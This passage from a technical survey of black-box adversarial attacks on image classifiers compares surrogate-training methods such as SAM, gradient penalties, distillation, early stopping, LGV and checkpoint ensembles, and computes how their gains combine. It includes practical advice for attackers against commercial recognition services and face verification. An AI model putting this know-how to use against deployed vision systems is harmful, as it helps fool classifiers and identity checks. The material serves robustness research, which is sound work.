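| ImageNette: Xception | 8.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 | 24.9 | +0.3 | 19.5 | 23.2 | −0.4 |

Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, SAM adds 21.8 points to the standard surrogate's success and JR adds 19.9. Together they add 28.8, less than the sum of 41.7. The pair is still the best of the four surrogates, and an attacker who already uses SAM gains 7 points by adding JR. If the four errors are independent, the 12.9-point shortfall has an error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

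Part of the shortfall comes from the ceiling at 100%, since adding the two gains predicts a success rate of 96.0%. One way to allow for the ceiling is to convert each success rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This scale has no upper limit, and a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 90% to 96%. In log-odds, SAM adds 0.99 and JR adds 0.88, but the pair adds 1.42 instead of 1.87. If the two gains had added fully on this scale, the success rate would have been 88.5% instead of the measured 83.1%. The ceiling therefore explains a little more than half of the gap between 96.0% and 83.1%.

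Targeted attacks confirm that the 100% ceiling on success rates does not fully explain the shortfall, because their success rates at this budget are far below it. Against the same ResNet50, the standard surrogate reaches 18.3%, SAM 35.0% and JR 38.6%. Adding both gains to the standard surrogate's rate predicts 55.3%, but SAM and JR combined reach 44.2%.

A likely reason is that the effects of SAM and JR partly overlap. Both make the surrogate smoother. With VGG16 as the target, SAM raises the gradient cosine by 0.055 and JR by 0.044. If these gains were fully additive, the pair would raise it by 0.099, but the measured increase is 0.078.

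On ImageNette the gains come closer to adding up. For MobileNetV2 and Xception, the interactions are within about a point of zero, but the error on each ImageNette interaction is between 4 and 9 points, so the data are compatible with both exact addition and a moderate overlap. Comparing in percentage points can also make a combination look better when success rates are very low. The interaction of SAM and JR against MobileNetV2 is positive in percentage points but −0.24 in log-odds, which is still smaller in magnitude than the −0.45 for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

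The evidence that the pair outperforms SAM alone is weaker than the evidence that either outperforms standard training. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarial examples made with SAM fooled ResNet50 66.1% of the time and those made with the pair 69.8%. This 3.7-point difference is well inside the error bar of 8.6 points on SAM's result.

### SAM with input-gradient regularization

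IR looks similar to JR, but it combines much less well with SAM on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, SAM with IR fools ResNet50 64.7% of the time, compared with 76.1% for SAM alone. Adding IR to SAM lowers the success rate by 6 points against VGG16, 16 against InceptionV3 and 23 against DenseNet121, where the combination does worse than standard training.

The ceiling cannot explain this result. Adding IR to standard training raises success against ResNet50 by 8 points, while adding it to SAM lowers success by 11. Changing the scale could alter the size of these effects but not their direction. The same reversal occurs against VGG16 and InceptionV3. Against DenseNet121, IR lowers success whether it is added to standard training or to SAM.

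Adding SAM to IR raises success by only 1.7 to 2.6 points across the four targets, so the surrogate with both choices behaves much like one trained with IR alone. This is probably because IR removes most of SAM's benefit to gradient direction. Against VGG16, SAM's improvement in the cosine falls from 0.055 to 0.012 when IR is present, close to the negligible change from IR alone.

In return, IR makes the surrogate smoother, which should help more at larger perturbation budgets. The targeted PGD results on CIFAR-10 fit this expectation. The table shows how many points a SAM surrogate gains or loses when IR is added.

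| Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −6.4 | +7.1 | +6.9 |
| VGG16 | −1.7 | +10.0 | +7.8 |
| InceptionV3 | −11.9 | +1.1 | +5.2 |
| DenseNet121 | −25.3 | −9.2 | +0.1 |

Under targeted PGD, an attacker limited to 4/255 should therefore leave IR out, while one allowed 16/255 can benefit from it. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, the pair is 1.1 to 2.4 points behind SAM against all four targets, although those gaps are within the error bars.

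On ImageNette, IR adds to SAM's benefit instead of cancelling it. The pair beats both SAM and IR alone in all 12 untargeted PGD comparisons (four targets at three budgets). Against MobileNetV2 at 8/255, for example, SAM alone reaches 42.3%, IR alone 65.2%, and the pair 78.5%. In targeted attacks, the only exception is VGG16 at 4/255, where the pair scores 5.9% and SAM 6.1%. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same three training runs per setting. Some error bars also exceed 10 points, but the contrast with CIFAR-10 is still large.

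Part of the contrast could come from the strength of the IR penalty. On CIFAR-10, IR lowers the surrogate's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.8%, and combining it with SAM gives 92.7%. On ImageNette, IR lowers it from 96.7% to 96.1%, and the combination gives 96.5%. The penalty may therefore have a stronger effect on the smaller images. Zhang and colleagues list the strengths they used for single choices but not for pairs, and they report only one surrogate for each pair. A milder IR penalty might combine well with SAM on CIFAR-10 too.

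The same uncertainty applies to the successful pair, SAM and JR. Adding JR increases the total regularization, and a larger SAM radius $\rho$ might have had the same effect. *Going Further* (2023) found that SAM and all its tested variants produce better surrogates when $\rho$ is large. Zhang and colleagues published transfer results for only one radius per dataset, so their results don't show whether SAM with JR would beat SAM alone at a larger radius.

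The ImageNette adversarial images were also tested on three commercial image-recognition services, run by Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. SAM with IR beat both SAM alone and IR alone in all six untargeted comparisons, which covered each service at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Against Baidu's service at 8/255, the combination gained 24.2 points, close to the sum of the separate gains (7.2 and 15.8). SAM with JR beat JR alone in only two of the six comparisons. IR is therefore the better partner for SAM against these services, while JR is the safer one on CIFAR-10, but the service results have no error bars.

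### Image mixing with a teacher's labels

Mixup and CutMix lowered transfer substantially in the single-choice grid. But Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, found that mixing images helps when another network provides the labels. They call a surrogate trained this way a dark surrogate model, after "dark knowledge", an older term for the information in a classifier's full set of output probabilities.

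Training starts from an ordinary pretrained classifier, the teacher. At each step the attacker mixes pairs of training images, runs the teacher on every mixed image and trains a new surrogate to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The true labels play no part. Ordinary CutMix, by contrast, computes the label from the area of the pasted patch:

$$\tilde y_{\text{CutMix}}=\lambda e_y+(1-\lambda)e_{y'},\qquad \tilde y_{\text{teacher}}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(f_T(\tilde x)\right).$$

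Here $\tilde x$ is the mixed image, $e_y$ and $e_{y'}$ are the one-hot labels of the two original images, $\lambda$ is the share of the mixed image's area taken from the first image, and $f_T$ gives the teacher's logits. Suppose a patch from a photograph of a dog covers 40% of a mixed image but contains only grass. The CutMix label still assigns 40% probability to the dog class. The teacher's label depends on what the teacher recognizes in the image and can give some probability to classes that resemble the visible objects.

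On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues attacked three standard networks and six with defences, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the average untargeted success with a ResNet18 surrogate. The result for teacher labels without mixing appears only in their plots, where it is higher than for standard training and lower than for teacher labels with mixing.

| | Original images | CutMix images |
|---|---|---|
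| Ordinary labels | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| Teacher's labels | Between 60.4% and 78.3% | 78.3% |

CutMix lowers attack success by 8.4 points with ordinary labels but raises it with the teacher's labels. The interaction is between +8.4 and +26.3 points, depending on the missing value. Because the effect changes sign, converting the results to another scale could not remove the interaction. Mixup and Cutout follow the same pattern. With ordinary labels they average 53.5% and 58.4%, both below the baseline, but each improves the surrogate with the teacher's labels.

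On CIFAR-10, mixing matters even more. Yang and colleagues ran single-step FGSM attacks from surrogates of three architectures, testing each on the other two. Teacher labels without mixing changed success by only −1.8 to +3.1 points, and adding CutMix raised it by a further 17 to 26 points. For example, success from ResNet18 to DenseNet121 was 73.0% with standard training, 74.1% with teacher labels and 90.7% with both. The experiment did not include a surrogate trained with CutMix and ordinary labels. Going by the drops in success that Zhang and colleagues measured for that choice, the interaction would be strongly positive here too.

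Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the teacher's confidence. A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigns almost all the probability to one class for nearly every training image, so its outputs hardly differ from the ordinary labels. CutMix produces images on which the teacher is less confident, and roughly 40% of the resulting labels are visibly softer. ImageNet is harder, and the teacher's labels are informative even on unmixed images.

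Teacher labels had a clear effect of their own in a further test on face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The surrogate came from a classifier trained to tell many people apart. In attacks that try to hide a person's identity from the ArcFace system, success rose from 77.4% to 84.2% with teacher labels alone, and to 90.3% with CutMix as well.

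The results also suggest a qualification to the idea that altered training data makes a surrogate's gradients less like the target's. CutMix alters the images in the same way in both rows of the table, but transfer falls only with ordinary labels. Transfer may depend mainly on whether the surrogate still learns the function that a standard network computes. A teacher trained on the original data defines that function on mixed images too, and imitating the teacher on those images could keep the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's. This is a conjecture, since Yang and colleagues didn't measure gradient similarity.

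One experiment on unmixed ImageNet images blended the teacher's probabilities with the true label in varying proportions. Attack success rose steadily with the teacher's share and was highest when the true label had no weight.

The teacher's architecture is also a training choice, and Yang and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three surrogates and three teachers. The averages over the same nine ImageNet targets are as follows.

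| Surrogate | ResNet18 teacher | DenseNet121 teacher | MobileNetV2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 78.3% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 90.2% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.2% | 59.6% | 60.8% |

DenseNet121 is the worst teacher for every surrogate, including itself, even though it makes the best surrogate with every teacher. The teacher's effect is fairly consistent across surrogates, except that a MobileNetV2 teacher helps the other two architectures far more than it helps another MobileNetV2. None of the three surrogates learns best from a teacher with its own architecture.

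Yang and colleagues used a slightly robust ResNet18, adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, as the teacher. In targeted attacks, the student's success was 6.9 to 18.1 points higher than the teacher's. This shows that the benefits of small-budget adversarial training can persist after distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs. The comparison can't measure the interaction between adversarial training and distillation, because it doesn't include a student of a standard teacher under the same targeted attack.

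### SAM with self-distillation and weight scaling

Wu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, built a surrogate from three ingredients and removed some of them in turn. They start with a pretrained classifier and fine-tune a copy of it with SAM. They then train the original to match the copy's output probabilities, again with SAM, so that the match holds even when the weights move a little:

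$$\min_{\omega}\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_{\text{copy}},\,q_{\omega+\varepsilon}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two networks' probabilities $q$ differ, and $\omega$ denotes the weights of the network being trained. Wu and colleagues call this procedure sharpness-aware self-distillation (SASD).

The last ingredient, weight scaling, needs no training. The attacker multiplies the network's weights by 0.93. This is meant to imitate a large ensemble of networks, each with a random 7% of its convolutional weights set to zero. Each weight is kept in 93% of these networks, so its average is 0.93 times the original, and if the changes are small, the network with average weights behaves roughly like the average of the networks. The match is loose, since the scaled network's logits differ from the ensemble's by about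 30 units, compared with a standard deviation of about 27 among the ensemble's members. Still, the scaled network performs about as well as the ensemble in attacks.

The table gives targeted success rates, as percentages, with a ResNet50 surrogate at a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate | InceptionV3 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 7.7 | 63.7 | 56.2 |
| Weight scaling only | 35.0 | 84.7 | 77.8 |
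| Fine-tuning with SAM only | 29.6 | 87.7 | 79.5 |
| Distillation with SAM from the unmodified network | 32.2 | 87.1 | 81.3 |
| SASD (both steps) | 46.5 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
| SASD, with true labels added to the distillation loss | 38.5 | 90.7 | 84.9 |
| SASD and weight scaling | 70.3 | 93.0 | 88.7 |

SASD and weight scaling were tested both separately and together, so their interaction can be calculated. In log-odds, they overlap by about the same amount on all three targets, with an interaction of −0.86 for InceptionV3, −0.90 for DenseNet121 and −0.82 for VGG16. In points, the overlap looks smaller on InceptionV3, where separate gains of 38.8 and 27.3 give a combined gain of 62.6. That is 3.5 points short of their sum, compared with 19 to 20 on DenseNet121 and VGG16. InceptionV3 looks different because the pretrained surrogate hardly ever fools it.

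Within SASD, either step alone produces most of the gain on DenseNet121 and VGG16. On InceptionV3, the hardest of the three targets, doing both adds another 14 to 17 points. However, both steps use SAM, and Wu and colleagues don't include a surrogate self-distilled with an ordinary optimizer. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from distillation and how much from applying SAM a second time.

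The row with true labels adds them to the distillation loss, which lowers success by 8 points on InceptionV3 and by less on the others. That version was also distilled for ten epochs, while the standard procedure takes less than one, so the two versions differ in more than the labels. But Yang and colleagues, with different surrogates and attacks, also got better results by leaving the true labels out.

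### Pairs without a test

These studies cover only a small part of the possible combinations. None of the three groups trained one surrogate with both SAM and small-budget adversarial training, which is probably the most obvious omission given how well each does alone. Adversarial training and IR have similar mathematical effects and produce similar gradients, so one might expect SAM with adversarial training to resemble SAM with IR, helping at large attack budgets and possibly doing worse than SAM alone at small ones on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with IR or JR is also missing, as is IR with JR, but these methods overlap so much that large extra gains would be surprising.

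Combining SAM, image mixing and a teacher's labels is more promising. Yang and colleagues used mixing without SAM, and Wu and colleagues used SAM without mixing, so no result shows whether the gains from the two methods add up. Cutout and label smoothing have not been tested with SAM or either input penalty.

Neither *Defense That Attacks*, from 2025, nor the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues fills these gaps.

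Compute is not much of an obstacle at CIFAR-10 scale. Testing every pair of the nine choices in the original grid, at one strength each, would take 46 settings (the baseline, nine single choices and 36 pairs). Zhang and colleagues trained 48 settings on CIFAR-10, not counting their two pairs, because they varied the strength of each choice. Testing all the pairs at two strengths would take more settings, but it could separate real interference from too much regularization.

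## Stopping time and the use of several checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 surrogate in their grid for the full 200 epochs (passes through the training set), but transferability often peaks much earlier. Training that long makes sense for a classifier meant for use, because accuracy often keeps improving until late in training.

### Undertrained surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and saved the weights after each epoch. They attacked every second saved version with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and tested the resulting images on separately trained targets. Their "fully trained" surrogate was the version with the lowest validation loss, which always came from epochs 80 to 89.

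I-FGSM images from the fully trained ResNet18 reduced the accuracy of a DenseNet121 target to 21.6% and that of GoogLeNet to 35.4%. Images from the best earlier checkpoint of the same ResNet18 reduced them to 2.1% and 5.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Adding momentum to the attack lowered DenseNet121's accuracy to 15.9% with the fully trained surrogate, but made almost no difference with the earlier checkpoint (2.2%).

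Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch after seeing the results, which would be unfair if that epoch differed between targets. For every attack but one, it was the same for all targets, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models of their own.

The benefit of undertraining varied more on ImageNet. Under the momentum attack, undertraining a DenseNet121 surrogate lowered a ResNet18 target's accuracy from 17.1% to 5.3%, but undertraining a ResNet18 surrogate lowered a DenseNet121 target's accuracy only from 15.1% to 12.6%. Undertraining MobileNetV2 surrogates had essentially no benefit.

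Miller and Vosoughi's explanation uses the same two quantities as the later grid. Gradient similarity to the targets jumped after epoch 30, when the learning rate first dropped. In many cases it then stayed high until the end, so it can't explain why transfer got worse again. Curvature in pixel space fits better because it had a local minimum at the best epoch for every architecture except MobileNetV2, which also benefited least from undertraining.

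### The learning rate and flat regions of the loss

The timing of the peak suggests that it depends on the learning rate, the size of the steps training takes in weight space. Miller and Vosoughi divided the rate by ten at epochs 30 and 60. The best surrogate came within about five epochs of one of those drops, whatever the starting rate. Transferability also rose and fell when a schedule raised and lowered the rate in cycles. The effect was weaker with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight separately.

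*Going Further* tested how learning-rate drops affect transferability. Adversarial examples from a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with drops at epochs 50 and 100, transferred best to each of ten targets between epochs 51 and 55. The researchers then trained five more surrogates, each with a single drop, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transferability peaked just after the drop in each case, although the peak was smaller for the drop at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transferability levelled off without peaking.

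They also measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights rather than the pixels. It fell abruptly at each drop in the learning rate, then slowly rose as training continued. They picture the loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between its sides. When the rate drops, the weights move down towards the floor, where the loss is fairly flat, and with more training they settle into a narrow hole. There the network fits the training data better, but what it has learned is more specific to that network.

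An older, competing account is based on robust features, which are patterns that still predict the class after a small perturbation of the image. On this account, a network learns robust features before brittle ones, so stopping early leaves a surrogate with mostly robust features. If so, a surrogate trained on images with mostly brittle features should keep improving as it learns them.

*Going Further* found evidence against the idea that early stopping works by favouring robust features. It trained surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly robust or mostly brittle features, and transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked and declined much as it did with the original images. In the reverse test, which used an ordinary surrogate to attack targets trained on the altered data, the same stopping time was best against both kinds of target. These results don't show that robust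 features are irrelevant to transfer in general, and small-budget adversarial training may still work partly through them.

The evidence for flatness is also incomplete. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from the last quarter of training, is known to find flatter solutions, but on CIFAR-10 it helped much less than stopping early.

### Early stopping compared with SAM

If sharpness makes a fully trained surrogate worse, an optimizer that avoids sharp regions should make early stopping unnecessary. The table shows the average untargeted success rates (%) that *Going Further* reports for ResNet50 surrogates over ten targets at 4/255. Training compute is measured in passes through the network, relative to a full standard run. LookSAM uses less compute than SAM because it calculates the extra gradient only once every five steps.

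| Surrogate training | ImageNet success | ImageNet cost | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full run | 17.8 | 1 | 56.1 | 1 |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0 | 0.77 | 70.2 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.8 | 1 | 60.3 | 1 |
| Small-budget adversarial training | 49.7 | 4 | 62.5 | 8 |
| SAM, large radius | 48.8 | 2 | 85.5 | 2 |
| LookSAM, large radius | 34.9 | 1.23 | 77.5 | 1.22 |

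SAM beats early stopping by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on ImageNet. The comparison is fair to early stopping because the researchers chose the stopping epoch using separate images and targets. SAM's radius in this comparison is six to eight times the usual 0.05. With the usual radius, SAM still beat early stopping in a related test, reaching 77.3% on CIFAR-10.

The gains from early stopping and SAM are not additive. SAM with a large radius transfers best at the end of training, so stopping it early brings no gain. On CIFAR-10, early stopping adds 14.1 points to standard training, so its interaction with large-radius SAM is −14.1 points or lower. This would be expected if both choices help by keeping the surrogate out of sharp regions.

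When the researchers varied weight decay, a ResNet50 surrogate did best with the same value as its targets, and a stronger penalty did not help. This suggests that the explanation is not simply stronger regularization.

Gains over a baseline trained to completion depend partly on when training stops. On CIFAR-10, SAM has a 29-point advantage over standard training, but stopping standard training earlier achieves nearly half of that gain.

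### LGV

An attacker can also use several versions of the surrogate instead of choosing one. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) starts with a trained classifier and continues training it with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a high, constant learning rate. For the paper's ResNet50, this is half the original training's initial rate. The high rate pushes the weights out of the region where training had settled. The attacker saves the weights four times per epoch for five to ten epochs. The name stands for "large geometric vicinity", the wide area of weight space that the saved versions cover.

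The attack is the usual I-FGSM loop, except that it shuffles the checkpoints and takes the gradient from a different one at each step. Each step still needs only one gradient, so the attack takes about as much computation as an attack on a single model. If a perturbation exploits a quirk of one checkpoint, the gradient from the next does not reinforce it.

Gubri and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. The table gives untargeted success rates (%) on ImageNet with a ResNet50 surrogate. "Noise" means adding random values to the weights, redrawn at each attack step.

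| Surrogate | ResNet50 | VGG19 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 45.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Original weights with noise | 60.6 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| Average of the LGV weights with noise | 90.2 | 47.4 | 13.5 |
| All LGV weights in turn | 95.4 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

The first four rows test location and noise in a two-by-two design. Moving to the average of the LGV weights helps much more than adding noise, and the gain from doing both is nearly the sum of the separate gains. In log-odds, the interaction is between −0.12 and −0.19 on the three targets, so the two gains overlap much less than those of SAM and JR did against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

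The average also lies in a flatter region. The largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is 558 for the original network, 168 for a typical LGV version and 30 for the average. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's loss surface resembles the target's but is slightly shifted. If so, an adversarial image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the target's peak, while one on a broad peak is more likely to have a high loss on both models.

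In the last row, the full set beats the average with noise by 20 points on VGG19, which flatness does not explain. The directions in which the LGV versions differ are therefore more useful than random ones. They also partly transfer between networks. Applying one network's differences to the LGV average of another gave a success rate 8.6 points higher than random noise did, but 7.5 points lower than the second network's own differences did.

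### The Bayesian surrogate

LGV collects a fixed set of weights. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a probability distribution over weights and draws new networks from it at every attack step. In the simplest version, the distribution is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w$, with the same variance in every direction. The attack raises the average loss of the sampled networks.

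Sampling works without any further training, but some of the sampled networks are poor classifiers. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore fine-tune $w$ so that the loss stays low even for the worst likely shift in the weights. They approximate that shift by a step of length $\lambda$ along the loss gradient, and update the weights using

$$\Delta w=\lambda\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla L(w)+\frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\nabla L(w+\gamma\Delta w)-\nabla L(w)\right].$$

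If $\gamma=1$, the two copies of $\nabla L(w)$ cancel and $g$ is exactly the gradient that SAM uses. The researchers set $\gamma$ to a small value, which makes the update an ordinary gradient plus a penalty on the gradient's length. In both cases the method is closely related to SAM, although it is derived from a different starting point.

They measured the contributions in sequence on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet18 surrogate, I-FGSM at 4/255 and six targets. Adversarial examples made with the original network fooled the targets 43.1% of the time on average. Sampling weights around that network raised this to 57.4%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 79.0%. Replacing the uniform Gaussian with SWAG, a Gaussian that also uses variances and correlations estimated from the path of the weights during training, gave 83.4%.

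Fine-tuning thus adds more than sampling does. But the sequence doesn't include a fine-tuned network attacked without sampling, so we can't tell whether the two gains are additive or how much of the total a single SAM-like surrogate could have achieved.

A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), combines the distribution over weights with random changes to the input.

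### Selecting checkpoints by accuracy gap

Ordinary training already produces many versions of a network, and Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, use those directly. They save checkpoints during a 100-epoch run and calculate the gap between training and validation accuracy for each one. A large gap is a sign of overfitting, which they expect to harm transfer. Checkpoint $t$, with gap $a_t$, gets the weight

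$$p_t=\frac{e^{-k a_t}}{\sum_{j}e^{-k a_j}},$$

with $k=1$. They discard checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value, then take the rest in order of weight until the weights sum to 98%. On ImageNet this leaves about 40 checkpoints. For the rule to be that selective, the gap has to be in percentage points, so that each extra point divides the weight by about 2.7.

The weights serve only to choose the checkpoints. The attack then averages the gradients of all the chosen ones equally at every step.

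With a ResNet18 surrogate on ImageNet at 16/255, this attack fooled four convolutional targets 89.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.8% when checkpoints were selected uniformly. Adding the checkpoints with the largest gaps lowered success, which agrees with the evidence that late training harms transfer. However, the gap usually widens when the learning rate drops, and the experiments do not separate the effect of overfitting from that of the learning rate schedule.

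LGV reached 85.2% in the same test, after Li, He and colleagues changed it to average 40 versions per step like their own method. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10, where their method scored 99.9% and LGV 62.3%. That LGV score is well below that of a single standard ResNet18 at the same budget in the grid by Zhang and colleagues, so LGV's settings were probably a poor fit for CIFAR-10 in this test.

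A more informative comparison used 40 finished networks, ten of each of four architectures. Attacking them together gave 98.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than attacking the 40 checkpoints from one run. Neither method has much room to improve at this budget, but the result suggests that checkpoints from one run can replace a large collection of separately trained networks. The checkpoint method also depended less on the optimizer than the single undertrained surrogate did, and gave 98.3% when the run used Adam.

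### LGV on a SAM surrogate

SAM improves the starting network, and LGV turns a starting network into a set of networks, so it seems natural to combine them. Zhang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate of 0.05, varying the optimizer LGV uses for fine-tuning. The table shows untargeted success (%) against ResNet50 at 4/255. The surrogates come from new training runs, so the first column differs slightly from the earlier results for the same choices.

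| Starting surrogate | No LGV | LGV with SGD | LGV with SAM | LGV with SAM + JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 76.8 | 70.8 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| SAM + JR | 81.2 | 73.8 | 82.5 | 83.8 |

Ordinary LGV, which fine-tunes with SGD, makes both surrogates worse. The 6-point drop for SAM is within the error bars, but the 7.4-point drop for SAM with JR is not. Success also fell in all 32 comparisons, which covered the two surrogates, four targets, two budgets, and targeted and untargeted attacks. When LGV used SAM instead of SGD, the set of checkpoints did better than the single surrogate it started from.

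Zhang and colleagues think that SAM finds a region of weight space that is good for transfer, and that SGD at a high learning rate moves the weights out of that region toward a lower training loss. Their targeted results against DenseNet121, also at 4/255, show more of the pattern because they include a standard starting network.

| Starting surrogate | No LGV | LGV with SGD | LGV with SAM | LGV with SAM + JR |
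|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| SAM | 55.8 | 51.3 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| SAM + JR | 64.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 70.0 |

Before LGV, the SAM surrogate leads the standard one by 19 points, but LGV with SGD removes this lead. LGV with SAM brings the standard network to 65.7%, which is at least as good as the result from a SAM start. The optimizer used last therefore matters more than the one used first, and an attacker who wants both SAM and LGV should use SAM while collecting the weights. The starting point still matters somewhat, since SAM with JR keeps a lead of about 7 points over the standard start even after fine-tuning with SGD.

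On ImageNet at 4/255, *Going Further* reports an average of 53.5% for LGV on a standard ResNet50 and 54.7% for LGV on a SAM one, both with SGD fine-tuning. A single SAM surrogate reaches 48.8%, so here LGV with SGD improves on SAM, and does so against nine of the ten targets. The interaction between SAM and LGV is still strongly negative, at about −30 points or −1.4 in log-odds, because SAM adds 31 points without LGV and only 1.2 with it.

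The results on both datasets are consistent with SGD fine-tuning bringing standard and SAM surrogates to about the same level of transferability. Fine-tuning would then hurt a SAM surrogate that started above that level, as on CIFAR-10, and help one that started below it, as on ImageNet. Flatness might explain this, since a high learning rate moves a standard network to a flatter region but could move a SAM network to a sharper one. The flatness explanation is a guess, because neither study measured the sharpness of a SAM surrogate before and after LGV.

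The Bayesian surrogate avoids the conflict because its fine-tuning resembles SAM and the sampling that follows involves no further training that could undo it. Li, He and colleagues tested checkpoint selection only with SGD and Adam. The corresponding experiment would be to choose checkpoints from a SAM run. Since SAM surrogates with a large radius transfer best at the end of training, a rule that favours earlier checkpoints might not suit them.

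### What each method costs

Methods that use several versions of a network can be expensive in training, in the attack itself, or in both.

| Method | Training | Gradients per attack step |
|---|---|---|
| LGV with SGD | 5 to 10 epochs from a finished network | 1 |
| LGV with SAM | The same, at about twice the cost per epoch | 1 |
| Bayesian surrogate | Fine-tuning with two gradients per update | 1 for each sampled network |
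| Checkpoint selection | One full run with saved checkpoints | About 40, or 4 in a cheaper version |

LGV requires the least training from an attacker who can download a finished classifier, since its ten extra epochs are about 11% of a 90-epoch ImageNet run. Checkpoint selection adds no training to a normal run, but the attacker usually has to do that run because published classifiers rarely come with their intermediate weights. A version of checkpoint selection that uses less compute picks four of the selected checkpoints at random for each attack step, which lowers success on the convolutional ImageNet targets from 89.1% to 82.1%.

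Early stopping takes 0.36 of a full training run on CIFAR-10, not counting the search for the right epoch. *Going Further* searched by attacking the surrogate at every epoch and testing the resulting images on a separate group of trained models. An attacker without such models could stop a few epochs after a drop in the learning rate, which is close to the best point in most of the measurements.

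The CIFAR-10 results also suggest a way to get the benefits of SAM with less compute. Training with SAM throughout doubles the compute, while a standard 200-epoch run followed by ten epochs of LGV with SAM would need about 1.1 times as much as the standard run alone. Against ResNet50 at 4/255, Zhang and colleagues measured 79.5% for LGV with SAM after standard training and 76.8% for a single surrogate trained with SAM from the beginning.

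## Training gains compared with gains from better attack algorithms

An attacker can either retrain the surrogate or keep it and improve the attack algorithm, which takes no training. The training grids run the same few simple attacks on every surrogate, so they can't show which option helps more. TA-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers both options and some combinations of them.

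### A plain and a strong attack on the same surrogates

The TA-Bench attacks start from 5,000 ImageNet photographs and run for 100 steps at a budget of 8/255. The plain back-end is I-FGSM. To find a stronger one, Li and colleagues tried combinations of momentum and image transformations on ten surrogates and ranked them by average target accuracy. The best combination makes four random changes before computing each gradient:

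- It adds uniform noise to the image.
- It removes half of the perturbation, patch by patch.
- It resizes and pads the image.
- It shifts the image by up to three pixels.

It then updates the image with a form of momentum. Because it uses only one altered copy per step, it needs no more gradients than I-FGSM. Most of the improvement seems to come from the transformations. With a ResNet50 surrogate, momentum alone lowers average target accuracy from 87.8% to 82.4%, while the full combination lowers it to 35.7%. Adding more transformations usually helped, but adding image scaling to the best combination made the attack slightly weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that too many changes leave an image that no longer resembles the training data.

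They ran both back-ends on five versions of ResNet50 and tested the images on nine other networks. LGV collects checkpoints at a high learning rate, and the Bayesian surrogate samples its weights from a distribution. DRA (distribution-relevant attack) is a kind of fine-tuning explained below. The table gives average target accuracy (%) and each kind of training's gain in points over the standard surrogate.

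| ResNet50 surrogate | Plain attack | Strong attack | Training gain, plain | Training gain, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.79 | 35.70 | | |
| Adversarially trained (RFA) | 47.49 | 43.00 | +40.3 | −7.3 |
| DRA | 48.55 | 51.10 | +39.2 | −15.4 |
| LGV | 74.84 | 31.82 | +13.0 | +3.9 |
| Bayesian (MoreBayesian) | 63.40 | 27.09 | +24.4 | +8.6 |

Switching from the plain attack to the strong one gains 52.1 points on a standard surrogate, while the best surrogate training gains 40.3 points under the plain attack. Under the strong attack, the best training adds only 8.6 points, and the adversarially trained and DRA surrogates, which lead under the plain attack, do worse than the standard surrogate.

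The floor at zero accuracy explains only part of the overlap between the gains from training and from the attack. If the effects of the Bayesian surrogate and the strong attack had added fully in log-odds, average accuracy would have been 11.8% instead of 27.1%. A likely reason is that sampling weights and transforming images both stop the perturbation from relying on details of one network's response to one exact image.

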